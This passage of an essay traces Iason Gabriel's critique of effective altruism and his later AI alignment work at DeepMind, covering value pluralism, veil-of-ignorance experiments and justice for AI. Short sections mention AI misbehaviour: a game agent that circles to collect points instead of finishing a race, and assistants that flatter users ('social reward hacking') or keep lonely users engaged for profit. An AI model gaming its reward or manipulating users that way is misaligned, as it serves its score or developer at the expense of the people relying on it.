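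This is a persuasive account of how successful movements worked, but it leaves out the many groups that devoted themselves to a single cause and achieved nothing. Including them might make constancy look less useful. Gabriel also suggests a division of labour, in which effective altruists stay flexible and form partnerships with organisations that stick to one cause. This works only if the funder commits for long enough. If a campaign needs twenty years and looks hopeless in the eighth, a donor who recalculates every year will leave at the wrong time. A cause-neutral donor can foresee this and promise money for the whole period, but then cannot leave if the campaign really is hopeless.

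A more radical version of the objection is that nobody can measure such commitments well enough to compare them with nets. To judge whether capitalism causes poverty, or whether a mass movement could change it, people have to interpret history and guess how others will act. Someone who devotes their life to that kind of change might also have to refuse the well-paid jobs that make large donations possible. The reply is that some uncertain judgements are still better than others, and donors have to make them. But effective altruists who rely on such judgements can't claim that their advice is politically neutral.

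### Who controls the philanthropists

Gabriel saw good reason for governments to lead on public services, because politicians have to defend their decisions in public and voters can remove them. People who live with the results of a foundation's decisions have no such power, especially when the foundation is based abroad. He expected this lack of accountability to matter more as the movement grew. Once donors had used up the cheapest opportunities in global health, they would have to consider running services or reforming governments, which is much more political.

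Gabriel also shared Acemoglu's worry that charities can weaken the state. *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (Lechterman 2020) explains how this might happen. Free nets and medicines reduce the pressure on a government to pay for public health, and aid projects draw skilled staff away from public agencies. GiveWell had considered whether donations to the Against Malaria Foundation displaced government spending, and wrote in 2016 that it had "little sense of how important a concern this is". Lechterman thinks GiveWell should have taken the risk more seriously.

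The objection that donations can displace government spending is about results, so an evaluator could try to measure the effect. If every $100 of donated nets led a government to cut its own spending on nets by $30, the donation would add only $70 worth. Better data would do less to answer Gabriel's point about democratic control, because people can reasonably object to having no say over their clinics even when the clinics are good.

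This worry is also in tension with Gabriel's wish for more campaigning. Lechterman points out that when affluent donors move their money from health programmes into political advocacy, they may drown out people with less money. He also expects effective altruists' preference for measurement to push them towards superficial policy changes rather than deeper reform. Gabriel recommends alliances with existing advocacy organisations. These would help with expertise, but they would help with accountability only if the organisations answered to the people they spoke for.

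### Berkey and Dietz on individual and collective duties

The philosopher Brian Berkey defended the movement in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017), arguing that no plausible version of the complaint about institutions conflicts with effective altruism's core commitments. If your money would help bring about a valuable reform, effective altruists can recommend spending it on that reform. If the campaign will fail because too few others will join, it is hard to see why you should support it instead of helping someone you can reach. Berkey adds that reform is slow, so many of the people who gain from it will not be those a donation could help now. Choosing reform therefore means leaving some of today's poor without help, and he denies that respect for them could require this.

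Singer made a similar argument in 2015, and Kuhn's objection also applies to it, because effective altruists may not have looked hard enough for reforms worth supporting. Berkey says his argument is compatible with effective altruists spending most of their money on institutions.

In *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, Dietz (2019) looked for a problem that would remain even if everyone followed the movement's advice perfectly. In his example, two donors each choose between GiveDirectly and a campaign to lift restrictions on immigration. A gift to GiveDirectly gets one person out of poverty. The campaign would get millions out of poverty, but it succeeds only if both donors support it.

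| | You choose GiveDirectly | You choose the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **I choose GiveDirectly** | 2 people | 1 person |
| **I choose the campaign** | 1 person | Millions |

If we both choose GiveDirectly, neither of us can do better by switching alone, since that would cut the number of people helped from two to one. Each of us has done the most good possible given what the other did, but together we have missed the chance to help millions. Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete. He thinks that each person has a duty to do the most good individually, and that the group also has a duty to do the most good it can together.

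The logic is sound, but it matters most when donors cannot coordinate. If I can persuade you to join the campaign, then doing the most good individually already requires me to try. Effective altruists meet at conferences and share advice, so they can often persuade each other. Dietz uses the same fact to argue that they are organised enough to have collective duties. When donors can talk to each other, his principle and the individual one will often lead to the same choice.

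Dietz does not claim to know whether the movement was missing such an opportunity. Members of Giving What We Can had donated about $25 million by the time he wrote, and he considers whether they should have spent it opposing Brexit or Donald Trump in 2016. But Hillary Clinton lost after outspending Trump by about $370 million, nearly fifteen times what the members had donated. Dietz argues more convincingly that effective altruists may go on avoiding politics even once they are rich enough to affect it, because they look for neglected causes and political campaigns attract a lot of attention.

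Berkey disputed Dietz's reading in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2019). In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi also found that reading less promising than it looked, and proposed a version of the institutional critique aimed at the methods the movement uses in practice. This version is closer to Gabriel's complaint about how effective altruists form their judgements.

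Gabriel wrote in 2015 that people who benefit from global injustice owe something to its victims. Berkey's *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations* (2024) argues that effective giving is often among the best ways to meet such obligations. A donation can make up for some of the harm, but it does not stop the harm from continuing, and the people it helps may not be those the donor's country has injured.

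### Political neutrality and the 2019 chapter

After moving to DeepMind, Gabriel returned to systemic change in *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change* (Gabriel and McElwee, 2019), a chapter written with the philosopher Brian McElwee. They classify ways of doing good by how much each would achieve and how confident one can be of success. Effective altruists working on poverty tend to choose "low-value/high-confidence" programmes such as bed nets. Gabriel and McElwee argue that "medium-value/medium-confidence" political reforms are quite likely to be better bets.

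For example, if a health programme has a 90 per cent chance of producing 100 units of good, its expected value is 90. A reform with a 20 per cent chance of producing 1,000 units has an expected value of 200, even though it will probably fail. A donor who declines to fund the reform must either doubt the estimates or care about avoiding failure for its own sake.

Effective altruists cannot easily give the second reason, because they already support work to prevent human extinction, where any one donation has a tiny chance of making a difference but the possible benefit is enormous. Gabriel and McElwee infer that the movement has no simple bias towards certainty. They think it prefers to stay politically neutral, which they find understandable but mistaken. This refines Gabriel's 2017 article, which put more weight on a preference for trials.

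Berkey had made the same comparison two years earlier but reached a different conclusion. He thought effective altruists were mostly consistent, since they could accept long shots both at systemic reform and at preventing extinction. He suspected that many of their critics were inconsistent, because they favoured the first kind of long shot but thought the second misguided, and he could see no principle that justified the difference.

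Political neutrality may not explain everything either. Someone who counts all future generations will see far more at stake in extinction than in trade policy, so a much smaller chance of success could be enough to justify working on it. Trade reform also has organised opponents who will spend money to defeat it, while few people oppose preventing extinction. Some effective altruists also worked on political issues, including immigration and criminal justice, which a strict preference for neutrality would have ruled out.

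None of these explanations gives a donor reason to ignore reform within global poverty, where the choice is between bed nets and campaigns and the stakes for future generations are more nearly equal. The dispute there depends on whether particular campaigns are as likely to succeed as Gabriel and McElwee think. Evaluators will not find out if they avoid estimating those chances because the subject is political.

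## Justice and disagreement in Gabriel's alignment work, 2017 to 2026

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems act in line with suitable values or intentions. When Gabriel joined DeepMind, most people who worried about AI belonged to one of two camps, according to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, an account of a Guardian profile from June 2026. The safety camp feared a future superintelligence that nobody could control, and the ethics camp studied existing harms, such as biased facial recognition. For a time Gabriel was the only philosopher at a leading AI laboratory.

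In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel tried to connect the two camps. The paper's central question was close to one he had put to effective altruists: how should people with the power to do good act when others reasonably disagree about what is good?

### What an AI system should aim at

Some researchers hoped to solve the technical problem of getting a system to follow a set of values before tackling the moral problem of which values to give it. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it, because the way engineers build a system may suit some moral theories better than others.

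Gabriel's main example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Utilitarianism has the same structure, since it is the view that people should maximise total happiness. A designer could also write the priority principle into the reward by giving extra weight to gains for worse-off people. Rights are harder to include. If the designer subtracts 50 points for each violation, the agent will still violate a right whenever it expects to gain more than 50 points by doing so. Gabriel thinks the most promising alternative may be to let the agent maximise only within fixed limits, but someone has to specify every limit in advance, and agents tend to respect the limits only approximately.

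He had made a similar point about effective altruists, whose reliance on trials and DALYs drew them towards goals they could measure. Part of the newer argument is now dated. In 2020 Gabriel wrote that Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is, and that few systems came close. Language models now discuss reasons fluently, although that does not guarantee they will act on them.

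Gabriel then compares six possible targets for alignment: a person's instructions, intentions, actual preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. An agent that follows instructions can take them too literally. For example, one trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. A system that understood the designer's intention would avoid this mistake, but people also intend harmful things.

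Preferences inferred from behaviour can also reflect deprivation. Gabriel cites Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less, so a system that gave them what they seemed to want would reinforce their deprivation. He made a similar point in 2015 about people who choose to work in sweatshops. Better information would not correct every harmful preference, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

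Interests are the alignment target closest to welfarism, and Gabriel thinks they should at least limit what AI may do. But a society might avoid a riot by punishing an innocent person, and he says it would be wrong for AI to help. He prefers values because they let a system consider how well off people are relative to one another, what choices they have made, and whether an action violates a moral constraint. These considerations include equality, priority and rights, the values he had accused thick effective altruism of leaving out.

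### Three ways to choose principles

Gabriel mentioned Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism in a footnote to the 2017 article, but much of the argument in the 2020 paper depends on it. He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning, so building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

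He also explains why the "parliamentary model", a method associated with MacAskill and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, does not solve this problem. Under this model, a person who is unsure which moral theory is true gives each theory a probability and weighs the options accordingly. That may help one person decide, but other reasonable people will assign different probabilities. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which Gabriel wrote with Vafa Ghazavi, likewise treats moral uncertainty and disagreement between people as separate challenges.

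One source of shared principles is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. A religious believer may support human rights because life is sacred, while someone else supports them because they reduce suffering. Gabriel finds this promising but incomplete. Rights against violence have wide support but give little guidance on what a system should try to achieve. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. He also discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation. People may also mean quite different things by "fairness".

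Rawls's veil of ignorance does not rely on existing agreement. He asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and probably under some human control. He suggests more tentatively that they would favour equality or priority for the worst-off. On a strong version of that view, AI would have to benefit the world's poorest people to count as aligned. In 2017 he had only asked evaluators to accommodate donors who held such views.

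Social choice theory studies ways of combining people's opinions, and it shows why simply counting them may not work. Suppose three people rank three principles for an AI system:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Maximise welfare | Help the worst-off | Protect rights |
| **Ben** | Help the worst-off | Protect rights | Maximise welfare |
| **Cleo** | Protect rights | Maximise welfare | Help the worst-off |

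Suppose that, of three people, two prefer maximising welfare to helping the worst-off, two prefer helping the worst-off to protecting rights, and two prefer protecting rights to maximising welfare. Whichever principle wins, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings must break at least one of a few modest-looking conditions. Gabriel still sees value in voting and public discussion, because principles that people have endorsed have a legitimacy they could not get from a philosopher's argument.

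Gabriel's approach is not neutral between all moral views. He starts from the belief that people are free and equal, which some people reject, and he would restrict AI's use in oppressive practices even where most of the local population supports them. That seems right, but it imposes a value on those people. His approach would probably overrule fewer people than adopting a single moral theory would, which is an advantage, though a smaller one than imposing on no one.

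### Testing the veil of ignorance

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, with Gabriel as senior author, tested what people choose when they do not know their position. They recruited 2,508 people living in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with help from an AI assistant. The other three players were really bots. Some fields had many more trees than others, and a bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus. The participant chose whether the assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which favoured the richer fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. In the control condition, which made up half the design, participants knew their field when they chose. The others chose behind the veil and learned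 their field afterwards.

In an invented example, the assistant can add 10 trees to each of the two richer fields or 4 to each of the two poorer ones. A participant behind the veil has an even chance of getting a richer field, so the maximising rule would give them 5 extra trees on average and the rule favouring the worst-off would give them 2. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that people behind a veil would choose the maximising rule, while Rawls predicted that they would choose to protect the worst-off.

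Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. In the second study, which was preregistered and had 890 participants, the odds of making this choice were 2.6 times as high behind the veil as in the control group. If 40 per cent of the control group had chosen it, for example, about 63 per cent would have done so behind the veil. The effect also appeared in a study of similar size where participants moved an avatar and harvested trees in real time.

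The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to gain by switching. Of these, 66 per cent kept their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent in the control group. Among people who had first chosen to maximise and now stood to gain by switching, 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the control group kept their choice.

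Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants explained their choices afterwards, and people who have just decided to help disadvantaged players are likely to call the decision fair, which may partly account for the large figure. In the fourth study, participants behind the veil still tended to help disadvantaged players even though they knew the other players were bots, which is hard to explain by concern for other people.

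In the last study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil no longer had a statistically significant effect, although participants behind it still mentioned fairness more often than the control group. The researchers suggest that people may be less likely to reason effectively about moral principles that nobody has described to them in words. The result seems to depend on how the rules are presented, but the study analysed only 196 people and could have missed a real effect.

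The choice resembles the one in Gabriel's *Ultra-poverty* case. The experiments don't show how much total harvest people would give up for the worst-off, so they leave open how much extra weight to give the worst-off, as Gabriel had in 2017. They offered only two rules, whereas some earlier experiments had found support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and maximising the total above it. Weidinger and colleagues accept that a survey cannot settle which principles are right.

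### AI as part of society's institutions

Rawls's theory is about states, so it applies much better to AI systems in courts and welfare agencies than to charity evaluators. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel argues that these systems now help form what Rawls called the basic structure, the major institutions that distribute rights and opportunities.

He gives two reasons. These systems profoundly affect people's lives, because they influence who gets parole, housing, a loan or welfare payments. They also affect whether inequality grows over time. For example, a lender may label someone a bad risk and charge them more, which makes them more likely to default. Many decisions like this can leave people so badly off that they have to accept whatever terms richer people offer.

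Gabriel argues that Rawls's principles of justice apply to AI. On his view, citizens must be able to know and accept the grounds on which it affects them, so developers should test it and explain its performance in nontechnical language. A company's private goals alone do not justify using it in public institutions. People of similar ability should also have roughly similar prospects whatever their race, sex or class, so removing overt discrimination is not enough.

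Rawls's difference principle makes the strongest demand, allowing inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the worst-off. Suppose the worst-off people have 10 units of income under the current welfare system, and would have 12 under one AI design and 15 under another. The first design would raise their income but still fail the test, because the second would give them more.

Gabriel adds that a society cannot meet this demand by letting companies build what they like and then redistributing the profits. A system can damage people's standing and self-respect in ways that money may not repair. He had taken a similar view of poverty, wanting to change the institutions that produce it as well as help the people it harms.

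Gabriel's move to AI also narrowed the group he discussed. His work on effective altruism concerned what people in rich countries owe the world's poorest people. The 2022 essay is mostly about what a society owes its own members, and a system could do everything possible for the worst-off people in Britain while doing nothing for anyone in Malawi. The 2020 paper was more global in scope.

The essay also conflicts somewhat with Gabriel's pluralism. He writes that when AI becomes part of major institutions, the right goal for alignment is "not an open question", because principles of justice already supply it. But reasonable people disagree about justice too. A libertarian, for example, may accept equal basic liberties and reject the difference principle. Gabriel could reply that people would choose the difference principle from behind a veil of ignorance, but Harsanyi denied that they would.

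Philosophers disagree about how far these principles apply to the private sector. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that some include only legally coercive institutions in the basic structure, which leaves out private companies, while others include any institution with profound enough effects. Gabriel's argument is safest for courts and welfare offices. For systems outside the basic structure, such as search engines, he relies on the weaker claims that their makers must not undermine just institutions and that the public should have a say when a technology's effects are large enough.

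### Users, developers and everyone else

A personal AI assistant raises a different problem, because several people have an interest in what it does. Gabriel and his colleagues discussed this in their report *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). According to TNW, the report's central idea is that alignment is a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant that obeys its user can still be misaligned if it helps that user defraud someone else. One that keeps a lonely person talking because heavy use is profitable serves its developer at the user's expense. Gabriel uses the term "social reward hacking" for a related failure, where an assistant trained to please people learns to flatter them.

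On this account, Gabriel's earlier solution to disagreement carries over only partly. Under disjunctive advice, donors could follow different lists without constraining one another. An assistant could similarly let its users decide how blunt it should be or which charities it should favour. But a parole system has to apply the same rules to everyone, and even a personal assistant needs limits that protect people other than its user. To set these common rules, Gabriel needs a fair procedure as well as a menu of options.

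### How strong is the evidence of continuity?

Gabriel's alignment papers do not cite his work on effective altruism. The 2020 paper cites none of his earlier work, and the 2022 essay cites only the 2020 paper from his own work. Weidinger and colleagues cite both, along with a paper he co-wrote on human rights and AI, but nothing on charity or global poverty.

His remarks don't establish the connection either. In the comments that TNW reports from the Guardian profile, he calls himself a "card-carrying humanist" and compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, noting that for many people who lived through it, things got worse before they got better. The comparison shows concern for the people who lose from progress, but he does not mention effective altruism.

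The evidence therefore comes mainly from the arguments and the people involved. In the 2020 paper Gabriel thanks Ord, who had commented on his critique of effective altruism, and Shue, who had coined "yuppie ethics". He again draws on Sikkink's research into how moral norms spread, this time to argue that human rights have had some success in restraining governments. Later titles suggest he kept looking for principles people could justify to one another. *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites an article by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling on alignment as "the fair treatment of claims", and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites one by Sydney Levine, Gabriel and others that recommends a form of contractualism.

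These similarities are substantial, but they do not show that the dispute with effective altruists led Gabriel to his views on AI. A political philosopher who had studied Rawls but never encountered effective altruism might well have written about pluralism and the worst-off. The closest similarity is Gabriel's objection, in his writing on both subjects, that an approach that maximises total welfare leaves out rights and how benefits are distributed.

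### Ethics inside an AI company

In 2017 Gabriel worried that people affected by a foundation's decisions cannot vote it out. He raised a similar worry about AI in 2022, after almost five years at DeepMind, a private-sector AI lab. He wrote that unless citizens have a right to be consulted they would "cede too much control over the future to private actors".

His job at DeepMind has not stopped him from publishing arguments for public control, but it raises questions about independence. The 2020 paper lists DeepMind as his employer and declares no conflict of interest, although it discusses who should decide the values of AI. DeepMind's own ethics committee approved the veil of ignorance experiments. Neither fact is a reason to reject the work, but the company employs the people who set out standards for judging it, and nothing in the papers obliges the company to follow those standards.

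TNW reports that Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly because of Gabriel's work. It also reports that commercial pressure is growing and that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described the race between companies as "wartime". Helen King, who sets DeepMind's strategy on responsible AI, compared the job to that of a knife maker, who cannot control how people use the knife but can cover the blade and warn them. The comparison works less well for a large contract, since a company can decide whom to sell to and on what terms.

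Former staff have criticised those decisions. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying from the inside to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon, and says powerful people and institutions failed to keep their ethics promises under pressure. Turner says senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. Google then signed quietly, by Turner's account, and Hassabis maintained that its AI principles had not changed. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that the research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned over military contracts. Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, interviewed Liguori about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and reported that the resignation led Google to reverse its position on silencing former employees.

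These accounts come from people who left in protest, and they complain about Google's contracts rather than Gabriel's research. They still bear on his argument, because a team that improves how a model treats its users may have no say over which armies buy the model. Google faces some checks that a private foundation may not, including customers who can leave and regulators who can fine it. People living where a foreign military uses Google's technology have neither check, so they are in much the same position as people who depend on a foundation based abroad.
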